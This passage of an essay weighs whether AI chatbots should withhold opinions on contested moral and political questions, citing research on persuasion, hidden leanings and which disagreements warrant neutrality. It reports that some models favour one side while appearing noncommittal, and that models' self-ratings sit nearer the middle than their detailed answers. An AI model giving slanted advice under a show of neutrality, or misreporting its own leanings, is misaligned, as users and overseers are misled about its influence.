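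A conditional answer about divorce could say that it is acceptable if personal freedom matters most, but not if marriage vows are binding. This helps the user think without committing the model to either view. A rating of 5 gives the user no such help, and it commits the model to a position because it places divorce at a particular point on the scale. Venugopal warns that calling two options equally good is also a claim that needs support, and the same applies to a 5. A model that withholds its verdict on principle should therefore decline to give a number.

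There is also a practical case for reticence. ChatGPT and Gemini each have more than 900 million monthly users, and Timoneda cites experiments in which conversations with AI systems changed people's views on policy and their choice of candidate. One company's view of abortion, repeated in private conversations with that many people, could have more influence than any newspaper's.

Critics can reply that withholding an opinion doesn't remove a model's influence. Claude's advice usually favoured one side even when it presented several, and many models showed a leaning once they had to choose. A user who is told that a model has no opinion on a subject may trust slanted advice more than they should. Users also can't see how a model answers other people, so a climate sceptic who gets a noncommittal answer from Gemma can't tell that it gives most other users a clear one.

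Defenders of reticence could accept all this and ask for more openness rather than more verdicts. A model can decline to judge abortion while warning that its advice may lean one way, and a developer can publish how often its models answer different groups of users, as Timoneda recommends. This answers the complaint about hidden leanings if the warning is accurate. Models may not be able to warn accurately, since the self-ratings of the models that Kour and colleagues tested were often nearer the middle than their detailed answers.

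The other complaint is that reticence can make settled matters look open. Climate change is the easy case, because the evidence shows that humans are warming the planet, and Venugopal's argument doesn't justify avoiding the question. Moral questions are harder. A prompt never contains the information to settle whether a man may beat his wife, so the argument, read strictly, would require the model to ask which values the user prefers, which hardly anyone would defend. The model has to bring in some moral premises of its own, and the dispute is then about which ones.

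Developers can't base that decision only on how much people disagree, either. Countries disagree about homosexuality at least as much as about abortion, yet models tend to take a firm position only on homosexuality. Someone who believes that gay people's rights are not up for debate will think this is correct, but it means that a neutral answer on abortion depends on a prior judgment about which disagreements deserve neutrality. People in Egypt would make that judgment differently from people in the Netherlands.
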